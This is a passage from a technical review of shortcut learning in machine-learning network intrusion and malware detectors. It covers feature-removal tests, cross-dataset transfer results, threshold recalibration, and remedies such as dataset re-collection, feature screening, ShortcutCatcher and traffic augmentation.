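3. **Test both directions.** Remove the benign-looking trace from benign files, and add it to malicious ones. Count how many verdicts change and by how much the detector's scores move, because new errors and corrected ones can cancel out in the accuracy.
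4. **Run a control alteration.** Replace the suspected value with one from another example of the same class. The input suffers similar damage, but the class information remains. If the score falls as much as in the real test, the damage may be the cause.
5. **Remove the feature and retrain several times.** Then remove an equal number of random features and retrain in the same way. The useful figure is

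   excess loss = loss without the suspects − average loss without random features.

When the suspected features are compared with 19 random groups, an ordinary group would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest loss in performance when removed. The random features should vary about as much as the suspected ones, because removing features that never change is not an informative comparison. A retrained detector may also rely on substitutes for the removed features. These can be found by explaining the retrained detector, removing its strongest suspicious features, and repeating the process, as Jacobs and colleagues did with nPrintML. Related traces should also be altered together in the original detector, because testing them one at a time can miss redundant cues.

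The two results then need to be read together.

| After altering | After retraining | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score falls | Score stays about the same | The detector used the feature, but other features can replace it |
| Score falls | Score falls | The detector used the feature, and the others can't fully replace it |
| Score stays about the same | Score stays about the same | The detector ignored the feature, or had enough other cues |
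| Score stays about the same | Score falls | Possibly unstable training, so repeat the runs |

Removing or altering a feature does not by itself show whether the feature is an artifact. Removing the size of the server's reply from a Heartbleed detector could lower its score because that size is real evidence of the attack. Someone who knows the protocol and how the dataset was made still has to judge where the feature came from.

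An unchanged score is easy to misread. After an alteration, the detector may still have backup cues, as in the VPN case. After retraining, the new detector may have found another shortcut. The test may also have been too small to show a difference. For example, if a feature matters only for a rare attack that accounts for five of 1,000 test flows, a detector that goes from catching all five to catching none loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

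## Does failure on another dataset prove that a detector used a shortcut?

Researchers can test a detector on another dataset without first suspecting a particfeature, as they must when they remove or alter one. If the detector has learned one laboratory's TTL values or ports, it should fail on traffic from another laboratory. Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen argued for such tests in *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, because training and testing on one dataset can carry over the bias of a single network. Most detectors fail these tests, but a detector can fail for reasons other than a shortcut. It can also pass even if it uses a shortcut, because both datasets contain the same artifact.

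### Filling the matrix

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on dataset A and test it on dataset B without further training. They can repeat this for every pair of datasets, in both directions, and put the scores in a matrix. The diagonal holds the same-dataset scores, and the other cells show how well each detector transfers.

A low score on another dataset is hard to interpret if the datasets were also processed differently. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of two tools that record a flow's duration in seconds and in milliseconds. For a detector trained on one tool's output, every duration from the other would be a thousand times too large or too small. Label definitions and attack types should match too. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that traffic considered anomalous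 on one network may be benign on another.

The class ratio matters because F1 depends on it. If a share π of the test flows are attacks, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)f).

The next table uses invented recall and false-positive rates for one detector on two networks.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, half the flows are attacks | Natural share of attacks | F1, natural share |
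| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.82 | 10.6% | 0.41 |
| Network 2 | 50% | 2% | 0.66 | 7.3% | 0.57 |

The second network looks harder with balanced classes and easier with the natural ratio, although the detector behaves the same way in both tests. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) found a similar reversal in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, using two datasets of industrial and household devices. The table uses the natural attack shares of those two datasets.

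### Results for intrusion detectors

Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested four kinds of model on CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and corrected versions of both (LycoS) made with a different extraction tool. The table gives results for XGBoost and for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a much simpler model.

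| Trained on | Tested on | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost AUROC | LDA F1 | LDA AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 2017 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.690 | 0.965 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.264 | 0.804 | 0.391 | 0.817 |
| 2018 | 2018 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.798 | 0.941 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.446 | 0.792 | 0.484 | 0.851 |
| 2017, corrected | 2017, corrected | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.995 |
| 2017, corrected | 2018, corrected | 0.144 | 0.615 | 0.102 | 0.572 |
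| 2018, corrected | 2018, corrected | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.998 |
| 2018, corrected | 2017, corrected | 0.355 | 0.814 | 0.705 | 0.917 |

Over all four models, the average Matthews correlation was 0.95 within a dataset and 0.29 across datasets. The class ratio can't explain the drop, because attacks make up 17% to 27% of every version. Several of these pairs still did much better than guessing, since an AUROC of 0.8 is far above the expected 0.5. For those pairs, Cantone and colleagues are too harsh in describing the cross-dataset performance as largely comparable to chance.

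After the staged removal in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.81 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With the same features, it reached only 0.07 in the opposite direction. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.66 in the easier direction, slightly below the 0.67 that flagging every flow would have scored on this balanced data. It flagged 78% of the benign flows.

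Hakim and colleagues trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset. The models performed well on that dataset but not on two others, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance for random forests that had been 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on TON_IoT.

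No type of model transfers best in all these studies. *Evaluating the Generalization of Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2025) found that a neural network transferred better than traditional classifiers, but XGBoost beat RoBERTa, and plain LDA transferred best in the table above.

Apruzzese and colleagues advise against moving a trained intrusion detector to another network, because normal traffic varies so much between networks. They used a different design, in which the benign traffic always comes from the same network and only the attacks change. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) points out that this design does not test a detector on a completely new dataset. The design does show whether a detector recognises unfamiliar attacks among familiar benign traffic.

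They trained a separate random forest for each attack. The table gives the forests' F1 scores on four datasets converted to flows with the same software.

| Source of benign traffic | Own botnets | Botnets from all datasets | Own denial-of-service attacks | Denial-of-service attacks from all datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoT-IoT | – | 0.478 | 0.999 | 0.690 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.834 | 0.722 | 0.914 | 0.523 |
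| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.999 | 0.682 | 0.991 | 0.810 |
| ToN-IoT | – | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.893 |

The ToN-IoT detectors did well on botnets without having trained on any. But the scores for all datasets are optimistic, because Apruzzese and colleagues used labelled samples of each unfamiliar attack to choose the most suitable forest. A company facing a new attack would have no such samples.

### Is the threshold in the wrong place?

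A detector usually gives each flow a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. On a new network, attacks may still score higher than benign flows, even if nearly all the scores fall below the old threshold.

This seems to explain part of Cantone and colleagues' result for XGBoost moving from the 2017 data to the 2018 data. Its F1, its Matthews correlation of 0.357 and the 17% share of attacks imply a recall of about 15% and a precision of about 98%, so its threshold was far too high. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but with an AUROC of 0.804 it could not restore the near-perfect performance of 2017. On the corrected data, where the AUROC was 0.615, a new threshold would help even less.

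The matrix below uses invented numbers to show the two outcomes separately. Each network has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign flows, and each cell gives recall. Where a cell has two figures, the first is recall at the original threshold, and the second is recall after resetting the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the new network's benign flows.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
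| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98% | 6%, then 96% | 6%, then 7% |
| B | 40%, then 95% | 97% | 8%, then 9% |
| C | 5%, then 6% | 7%, then 8% | 98% |

At its original threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on A seems to fail equally badly on B and C, but its scores show how the two failures differ.

| Score | Attacks on B | Benign flows on B | Attacks on C | Benign flows on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
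| Above 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 900 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Below 0.2 | 40 | 950 | 930 | 950 |

A threshold of 0.2 catches 960 attacks on B but only 70 on C, where flagging 5% of flows at random would catch 50. The new threshold can be chosen from benign traffic alone, ideally from flows outside the test set. It should not be chosen to maximise F1 on balanced data, because the threshold with the highest F1 may be one that flags everything.

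A detector that recovers on B after recalibration may still have used a shortcut. Suppose an artifact added 0.4 to the score of every attack on A, and no attack on B has it. An attack that would have scored 0.7 with the artifact now scores 0.3, but real signs of the attack may still rank it above benign traffic. A lower threshold then compensates for the missing artifact. This recovery shows that the detector learned something useful, but not whether it also used the artifact.

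### Checking the other explanations

If recall stays low, as on C, several explanations remain.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that leaves a shortcut as a possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New attack types | Test only attacks found in both datasets, and report recall for each | Recall is low even on the shared attacks |
| Drift | Train on the early part of A and test on its later part, or use another dataset from the same period as A | The detector survives the passage of time but not the change of source |
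| Different recording or processing | Process both sets of raw packets with one tool | The drop remains |
| Different labels | Have experts relabel a sample of B under A's rules | The errors remain under the new labels |
| Features that can't separate the classes on B | Train and test on B | The new detector does well |

A large drop can have several of these causes at once, so passing one check doesn't rule out the rest.

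Different attack types may explain the one-way transfer between UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The two datasets share hardly any attack categories besides denial of service. The attacks in the 2018 data are mostly floods and repeated login attempts, so a detector trained on it could learn to flag large volumes of traffic and then miss UNSW-NB15's quieter exploits. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, but calculating recall for each attack could test it. High volume would be a legitimate sign of a flood, so a detector could fail on UNSW-NB15 without having learned any artifact.

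Even a test restricted to attacks that both datasets contain can compare different traffic, because attacks with the same name can differ. Cantone and colleagues trained separate detectors for the attacks that occur in both CIC datasets. For SlowHTTPTest, no detector had a Matthews correlation above 0.5 on the other dataset. Detectors trained on the LOIC flood in the corrected 2018 data recognized it almost perfectly in the corrected 2017 data, but those trained on the 2017 data mostly failed on the 2018 data. The flood's average packet length was always 140.571429 bytes in 2018, whereas the 2017 values formed three clusters, evidently because the same tool was run with different settings.

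Detection of web attacks also failed to transfer, but the detectors had done poorly on these attacks even within a single dataset, probably because there were so few examples. Those failures are not evidence of a shortcut. This is why it helps to train a new detector on B as well. If the new detector scores well on B, however, the result is also ambiguous, because it may have learned B's artifacts.

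The recording process can change an attack's features even when the attacker does the same thing. Yan and colleagues explain that recording equipment usually captures packets before the receiving computer has put them in order and discarded duplicates, so a poor connection changes the recorded sequence. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 has no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled the four flag features with zeros. Even a detector that had learned a valid rule about flags would have failed on that dataset.

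A feature can cause the drop only if the detector uses it, so another check is to find which features the detector relies on. Hakim and colleagues had replaced exact port numbers with broad ranges to prevent a shortcut, but their two best models still relied mainly on the ranges. The most influential range was 96 times as common in Edge-IIoTset's attacks as in Gotham's, and 435 times as common as in WUSTL's. This is a good reason to attribute the drop to the port ranges, although Edge-IIoTset's attacks may use those ports more often because they are different attacks. Ports can't be the only cause of such failures, since Hakim and colleagues cite work by Bilal and colleagues, who left out ports and addresses and still lost up to 30 points of F1 between datasets of this kind.

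### Tests between Windows malware datasets

Several Windows malware datasets use EMBER's feature format, which makes them easier to compare. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on EMBER's 2018 edition combined with BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. On held-out files from those sources, the best detector had an F1 of 0.983 and caught 97.5% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

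Their outside tests included SOREL-20M, TRITIUM (malware found in circulation in 2022) and INFERNO (malware made with attack tools used by security testers). Because SOREL-20M overlaps in time with the training data and TRITIUM does not, a drop in performance on TRITIUM alone would suggest drift. They also trained a second set of detectors after adding ERMDS, a collection of deliberately disguised programs, to the training data. If this fixed a drop, a lack of disguised programs in the original training data would be a likely cause. Vieira and colleagues conclude that such detectors are usable on ordinary computers, but that researchers need to examine carefully how disguise changes the features.

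They also list a 2023 study in which classifiers trained on EMBER, BODMAS and SOREL-20M had an F1 of 0.904 on TRITIUM and 0.959 on INFERNO. Performance fell much less than in the intrusion tests. INFERNO was meant to be evasive but was easier to detect than ordinary malware, perhaps because a few tools leave recognisable traces. Sharing a feature format also means that traces of compilers and publishers can transfer between datasets along with evidence of behaviour.

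The byte-sequence experiment by Raff and colleagues, described earlier, is a small train-and-test matrix for Windows malware, and its result is clearer. The detector trained on Microsoft's benign files did badly on the antivirus company's files, but one trained on the company's files did well on them, so the task could be learned from byte sequences. The shortcut could then be identified from the sequences that had been selected.

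### When good transfer comes from a shared artifact

The two CIC datasets are not very independent. The same institute produced both, using the same system to imitate users and the same tool, CICFlowMeter, to calculate features. A detector that learned a shortcut on one can therefore perform just as well on the other.

A shortcut likely helped detectors recognise botnet traffic across datasets. In one experiment, Cantone and colleagues gave detectors only the two most useful features for each attack. On the corrected data, the botnet was one of two attacks that these detectors recognised about as well across datasets as within them. Cantone and colleagues credit the corrected labels. But the destination port was the top feature for the botnet in both datasets, and all the botnet flows in each dataset used a single port. If both datasets had the same port, the detectors could have recognised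 the botnet by its port alone, in which case they would miss a botnet that used a different one.

Detectors trained on the 2017 FTP password-guessing attack also did very well on the 2018 version. Flood and colleagues had found that the 2018 attack went to a closed port, so the attacker could not have tried any passwords. The detectors must have recognised something else, such as the destination port, which Cantone and colleagues had kept as a feature.

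Using the same extraction tool on both datasets rules out a difference in tools as the cause of a drop in performance, but it can also introduce the same processing errors into both. Results on corrected versions of the CIC datasets give some evidence that shared errors may have helped some models transfer. When XGBoost was trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, its AUROC was 0.804 with the original versions and 0.615 with the corrected ones. LDA's AUROC fell similarly. However, the random forest's hardly changed, XGBoost and LDA did slightly better with the corrected versions when trained on 2018 and tested on 2017, and the corrected versions also left out the infiltration attack.

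Combining datasets can also create a new artifact. In another experiment, Apruzzese and colleagues trained detectors on one network's benign traffic and attacks from the other networks, then tested them on the same mixture. F1 was at least 0.997 for all four datasets in the earlier table. With UNSW-NB15's benign traffic, F1 was 0.999 on botnets from the other networks, whereas it had been only 0.834 on the dataset's own botnets. The detectors may just have learned to tell the networks apart.

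Apruzzese and colleagues say that such high scores need investigation. They consider an artifact less likely here because the borrowed botnet, from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, had been just as easy to detect in its original dataset. But an artifact could have made it easy to detect there too. A more direct check would be to run the detector on benign traffic from the network that supplied the attacks. If the detector flags that traffic as well, it has learned to recognise the network.

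### Combining transfer and feature tests

By itself, a cross-dataset test can show that a detector's score on dataset A does not predict its performance on dataset B. That may be all a company needs to know before buying a detector. But the test can't show why the detector failed, or whether new training data, a different threshold or removing a feature would fix it. A good result is also limited to the datasets tested, and is stronger evidence if different teams built them with different tools.

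To attribute a drop to a particular artifact, researchers need to change that artifact. One way is to give the attacks in A's test set the values that B's attacks have for the suspected feature, keeping the flows valid, and run the original detector again. The share of the drop that this reproduces is

(score on A − score on altered A) / (score on A − score on B).

If the detector scored 0.98 on A, 0.40 on altered A and 0.30 on B, the alteration would reproduce 0.58 of the 0.68 drop between A and B, or about 85%. This figure is only a rough guide because causes can overlap, and the control alterations from the previous section are still necessary. Researchers can also trace individual errors, as Jacobs and colleagues did when they linked nPrintML's missed port scans on campus traffic to its rule about a missing second packet.

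## Which remedies reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Once researchers have traced a detector's failure to an artifact, they can collect different data, correct the labels, remove features or change how they train the detector. Most of these remedies work best on artifacts that researchers already suspect.

### Matching the two classes

An attribute can't predict the label by itself if it is equally common in both classes. Researchers can arrange this by dividing the examples into cells, such as "Google Play, 2021", and keeping the same ratio of benign to malicious examples in every cell. The invented Android collection below shows the drawback of doing this with a one-to-one ratio.

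| Source and year | Benign apps available | Malicious apps available | Kept from each class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Play, 2021 | 9,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Google Play, 2022 | 9,500 | 200 | 200 |
| Other markets, 2021 | 400 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Other markets, 2022 | 100 | 4,500 | 100 |

Matching keeps 2,000 of the 29,000 apps, or 7%. Also matching on build tools would divide the cells further, and any cell with only one class would drop out. Researchers could instead keep all the apps and give the rare ones more weight. But then the 100 benign apps in the last row would have to represent a whole market, and any trait they happened to share could become a new shortcut.

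Matching also controls only for the attributes that researchers thought to include. In the packing experiments, for example, Mohammed and Zhang found that detectors trained on packed files of both classes relied on certificate traces.

A laboratory that records its own traffic can match the classes without discarding data. If every machine sends both attacks and ordinary traffic, a header value that identifies the machine no longer identifies the class. Using more machines and several attack tools also makes accidental differences between the classes less likely.

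### Collecting again after each explanation

Several of Trustee's developers also built netUnicorn, a platform that runs data-collection scripts on different networks. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, used the two tools together in a loop:

1. Train a detector and extract a decision tree from it with Trustee.
2. Have an expert check the tree's top rules for shortcuts and find out what in the network caused them.
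3. Change the collection script to remove the cause.
4. Collect a new dataset, train again and return to the first step.

They tried this on password guessing against a web server. They trained four kinds of model on traffic from their campus network and tested them on traffic from several commercial clouds. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | First dataset, campus | First dataset, clouds | Second dataset, campus | Second dataset, clouds | Third dataset, campus | Third dataset, clouds |
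| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In the first round, all four trees began with the rule "TTL ≤ 63". Almost all the campus machines that produced benign traffic had the same TTL, so the models flagged harmless cloud traffic with other values. The researchers used a more varied mix of machines for the second dataset, but the models then relied on the size of the server's first TCP window instead.

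For the third dataset, the researchers changed the attack tool to open a separate connection for each guess, which also slowed the attack down. They also added more benign traffic and made it more varied. The top rules now used packet sizes, which plausibly distinguish repeated login attempts from browsing. Since the first round, scores had fallen by 3 to 12 points on the campus data and risen by about 30 points or more on the cloud data.

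The third dataset changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The amount of data is unlikely to be the main reason, because doubling the second dataset with the original script gave scores of only 0.67 to 0.82 on the cloud traffic. Although the cloud traffic was never used for training, the researchers checked the scores on it after every round and gave the poor transfer as one reason for treating the window size as a shortcut. Traffic from a third network, kept aside until the end, would have given an independent result.

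Beltiukov and colleagues also tried to repair the second dataset without collecting new traffic. The last row shows the third dataset for comparison.

| Change to the second dataset | Neural network | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add small random noise to the window size | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Drop the window size | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
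| Create artificial examples between real ones | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Collect the third dataset instead | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

(The random forest's 0.95 in the last row is 0.93 in the paper's main results.)

Dropping the feature worked better than their description of all these alternatives as poor suggests. Deleting that one column brought the neural network and TabNet most of the way to the new dataset's scores, with almost no downside. But it made the other two models slightly worse, presumably because they then relied on another misleading feature. The noise was at most 5 bytes in either direction, so it could not hide a difference of hundreds of bytes between the classes.

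Changing the attack tool also lowered the scores. When the attacker used Hydra instead of Patator, the average F1 was 0.84. It rose to 0.93 after the researchers retrained the models on equal amounts of traffic from both tools. The test attacks still came from Hydra, so this result doesn't show that the models would recognise a third tool.

The script started at 80 lines, and the two revisions added only 10 and 20. But setting up netUnicorn's reusable tasks took about 900 lines, and users need a network on which they are allowed to launch attacks. Data collected with the platform can also still contain shortcuts. For another task, the researchers combined attacks they had generated with benign traffic recorded at the campus border. They did this to show how easily netUnicorn can collect data, but a detector trained on that mixture could learn to recognise where each class came from.

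Later tools give researchers more control over network conditions. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes NetReplica, an emulator that lets researchers set the capacity and other properties of a congested link. *Pramana* (Daneshamooz, Vuong and colleagues, 2026) combines NetReplica with a tool that operates real applications such as video calls. The prototype can produce the data for 27% of 255 experiments from 66 published papers. Daneshamooz, Vuong and colleagues demonstrated it on a classifier of congestion-control algorithms, so it is not yet known whether such data makes intrusion detectors more reliable.

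Researchers can also generate new attacks for an old dataset. *ConCap* (2025) describes a test in which five models were trained on benign traffic from the two large CIC datasets and SSH password guessing from either those datasets or a new generator, then tested on attacks from the other source. The paper concludes that the generated flows are compatible with the originals, but does not claim a general result. Compatibility suggests that the generator is realistic, but the generator adds variety only if researchers also change how the attack runs.

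### Correcting the labels

New data doesn't help if its labels contain the same mistake. If antivirus engines flag every file made with one packer, none of those files has a benign label, so matching malicious and benign files by packer would exclude all of them.

Delayed scans, as in EMBER2024, correct some early misses but not the errors that antivirus engines repeat in every scan. They also mean that the newest files are about three months old when they enter the dataset.

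Expert checks can find such errors, but each file takes ten hours, so analysts have to choose the files carefully. Suppose they spend about 1,000 hours checking 100 random files from a suspicious packer, all labelled malicious, and find that 20 are harmless. The true share of harmless files is then probably between 13% and 29%, which is enough to distrust the labels on that packer's files. If they instead spent the same time checking 100 random files from a whole dataset in which 0.5% of the labels were wrong, they would have a 61% chance of finding no errors.

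Labelling programs by their behaviour avoids relying on antivirus engines. This is easiest with known programs, as in Zhu and colleagues' ransomware test. Unknown files are harder to label, because a program that does nothing harmful during a short test may act only on a particular date, after a particular command, or when it can reach a particular server.

The evidence that these remedies improve labels is stronger than the evidence that they remove shortcuts. To show that a detector had stopped imitating the engines, researchers would have to retrain it on corrected labels and then test it on files where engines and experts disagree.

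### Screening features before training

Wang and colleagues developed BiasSeeker, which looks for suspicious features in the dataset, so it doesn't require a trained model. It extracts every header field from the packets, discards constant and trivial fields, and ranks the rest by how closely they are associated with the label. Someone who knows the protocols then reviews the highest-ranked fields.

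The ranking uses adjusted mutual information. For a feature X and label Y,

AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]).

I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. H is the entropy of the feature or label. E[I] is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled at random. Subtracting E[I] matters for fields with many values. For example, a serial number unique to each packet predicts every label in the dataset perfectly, but it would do the same after shuffling, so its AMI is 0.

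The maximum in the denominator can create the opposite problem. Suppose half the packets in a very large dataset are attacks, and the source address has 1,024 equally common values, each used by only one class. The address identifies every attack, but its AMI is only about 0.1 because its entropy is 10 bits and the label's is 1 bit. A yes/no field that matches the label 80% of the time has an AMI of about 0.28 and ranks higher. Addresses still ranked near the top in Wang and colleagues' tests, many of which had dozens of classes and so a higher label entropy.

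The reviewer sorts the suspicious fields into three groups, which BiasSeeker treats differently.

| Group | Examples | Check | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fields that leak the label | Addresses, ports, server names | Knowledge of how the dataset was made | Usually remove them |
| Absolute values that identify a session | TCP timestamps, sequence numbers | Does the AMI fall when differences replace the values? | Keep the differences |
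| Fields with little connection to the task | TTL, window size, checksum | Does the same class have different values in another dataset? | Remove or normalise them |

For the last check, Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each feature's distribution differed between the two networks using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size but only 0.06 for packet length. Window size therefore depends heavily on the network, and a classifier that relies on it may fail on a different one.

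Screening quickly reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, but it scores fields one at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination. In the earlier four-group example, neither the port nor the connection rate is informative about the label alone, but together they identify every attack. This is a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' argument that any feature used as a shortcut must have some mutual information with the label.

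Removing the listed fields can also destroy useful information. On a dataset with ten families of ransomware, removing addresses and ports lowered the NetMamba model's accuracy from 39% to 29%. This may have removed a shortcut, real evidence of which servers the malware contacted, or both. All the accuracy tests used random splits of the same datasets, so they can't show which explanation is right or whether screening improves generalisation. For the applications recorded on two networks, training on data from one network and testing on data from the other would have been more informative.

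### Removing features that fail elsewhere

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, replace the human reviewer with a second dataset. Their method needs a large training set and a small, labelled verification set from the conditions in which the classifier will operate. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
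2. Use an explanation method to find the k most important features. The default is five.
3. Remove one of these features, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on the verification set. Put the feature back and repeat for each of the others.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose absence gave the highest accuracy.
5. Return to the second step until no features remain, then keep the version that did best on the verification set.

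This method considers only features that the model uses heavily and removes those that hurt its performance in the new conditions, whereas ordinary feature selection removes features that the model hardly uses. The printed algorithm removes a feature in every round, even if accuracy falls, so only the removals up to the best version are evidence of a shortcut.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on identifying the application, website or type of service from encrypted traffic. In one test, the verification data came from a later period or, for one dataset, from newer versions of the apps. In the other, they also replaced the addresses in that data and shifted the TCP timestamps to imitate a different network. The table shows a random forest's F1, averaged over the classes, in percent.

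| Dataset (number of classes) | Training source | New traffic, before | New traffic, after | Altered traffic, before | Altered traffic, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPN services (6) | 53.9 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| Apps a month later (27) | 66.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Newer app versions (25) | 70.5 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Websites (120) | 61.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

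The threefold improvement is the rise from 11.4 to 36.4 on VPN traffic. Guessing among six equally common classes would score about 17, which is higher than the starting score, so even a moderate classifier would look like a large improvement. On new, unaltered traffic, three of the four datasets gained between 0 and about 4 points. A neural network did not improve on the altered VPN data.

The only measured baseline is the same classifier with all its features. That comparison doesn't show whether the search is worthwhile, because the researchers knew which addresses and timestamps they had altered and could have deleted those fields without it. The verification flows have labels too, so a fair comparison would also include a classifier that uses them as extra training data.

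The scores in the table come from a separate set of flows that was not used to choose the features. This keeps the scores from being inflated by features that happened to suit the verification flows. But the researchers had altered both sets in the same way, and they acknowledge some circularity. The unaltered traffic gives a more independent test.

The search revealed an artifact that Zhao and colleagues had not known about. In the app recordings, all the packets of a flow had the same TCP checksum, because the recording software had captured them before the network card calculated the real checksum. Since the dataset's builders had recorded one app after another, the checksum could help identify the app. The researchers had broken this pattern when they recalculated the checksums after changing the addresses. The search then removed the checksum fields. An automatic search can therefore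 find unsuspected shortcuts, but only if the verification data happens to break them.

The method tests each removal separately, so it can miss redundant cues, as in the VPN classifier with the missing Ethernet header. The result also depends on k, the number of features considered per round. On the altered app traffic from a month later, F1 was 17.3 with k = 1, 30.9 with k = 3, and 25.6 with k = 7. Zhao and colleagues say that the final scores show the true difficulty of the task, but another search or another model might do better. Running the method until no features remained took about two and a half hours on this dataset and required retraining the classifier more than 400 times. That is practical for a random forest but might not be for a large neural network.

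### Mixing traffic during training

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, so a model can't rely on details that the alterations disturb. Yan and colleagues developed a version for sequences such as the lengths of successive packets in a flow.

They use a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence as a sum of slow and fast waves. A gradual rise in packet length appears in the low frequencies, and rapid switching between long and short packets in the high ones. To mix two flows of the same class, they take the low frequencies from one flow and the high frequencies from the other:

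X[k] = X₁[k] if k < c, and X₂[k] if k ≥ c,

where X₁ and X₂ are the transformed flows, k is the frequency and c is the cut-off. They then convert the result back into a sequence. They do this separately within short windows, because a flow's behaviour can change over time, and first shift or alter a few packets to imitate an unreliable network. Flows from different classes get a simpler treatment:

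x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

With λ = 0.7, a malicious flow and a benign flow produce a mixture with the label "70% malicious".

The method assumes that the slow pattern determines the label. Yan and colleagues tested ten models on six training and test pairs. The table gives F1 scores for some of the results.

| Model and test | Different traffic, before | Different traffic, after | Same source as training, before | Same source as training, after |
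| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, other DNS servers and another tunnelling tool | 0.387 | 0.918 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| TMWF, CIC-IDS2017 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.805 | 0.622 |
| MATEC, CIC-IDS2017 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.340 | 0.520 | 0.769 | 0.827 |
| LSTM, real traffic from a later date | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Whisper, real traffic from a later date | 0.255 | 0.634 | 0.152 | 0.737 |

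Frequency mixing had the highest F1 in most cases when compared with six other kinds of augmentation, though its advantage was sometimes small. In the first row, for example, mixing whole flows with the simpler formula alone reached 0.904. Whisper's F1 rose even more on data from the training source, so its large improvement does not mainly reflect better generalisation. The augmentation seems to have made Whisper work on data where it had barely worked before.

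Higher recall also brought more false alarms. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 0.45%, or from 600 to 4,500 alarms per million benign flows. A stricter threshold can reduce the alarms. But in another test on the DNS data, when the false-positive rate was kept below about 0.1%, the LSTM with augmentation caught slightly fewer attacks than the LSTM without it.

Most of the test data also influenced the method's design. Before developing it, Yan and colleagues checked that low frequencies transferred better than high ones, using five of the six dataset pairs on which they later reported results. On the sixth pair, from CIC-IDS2017 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the method helped some models, but several still detected nothing.

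Frequency mixing also doesn't work on categorical features, such as the link-layer field that revealed which DNS traffic was malicious. The researchers removed that field and LUCID's other known artifacts by hand, which still required finding them first.

### Penalising rules that work in only some environments

Invariant learning uses differences between several training environments, such as years, markets or networks. It looks for a rule that works about equally well in all of them. One common objective is to minimise

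average of Rₑ + β × variance of Rₑ,

where Rₑ is the model's average loss (a measure of its errors) in environment e, and β sets the penalty for uneven performance. With β = 0, this is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment.

In the next table, the losses are invented and β is 10.

| Rule | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Average | Variance | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
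| Shortcut | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

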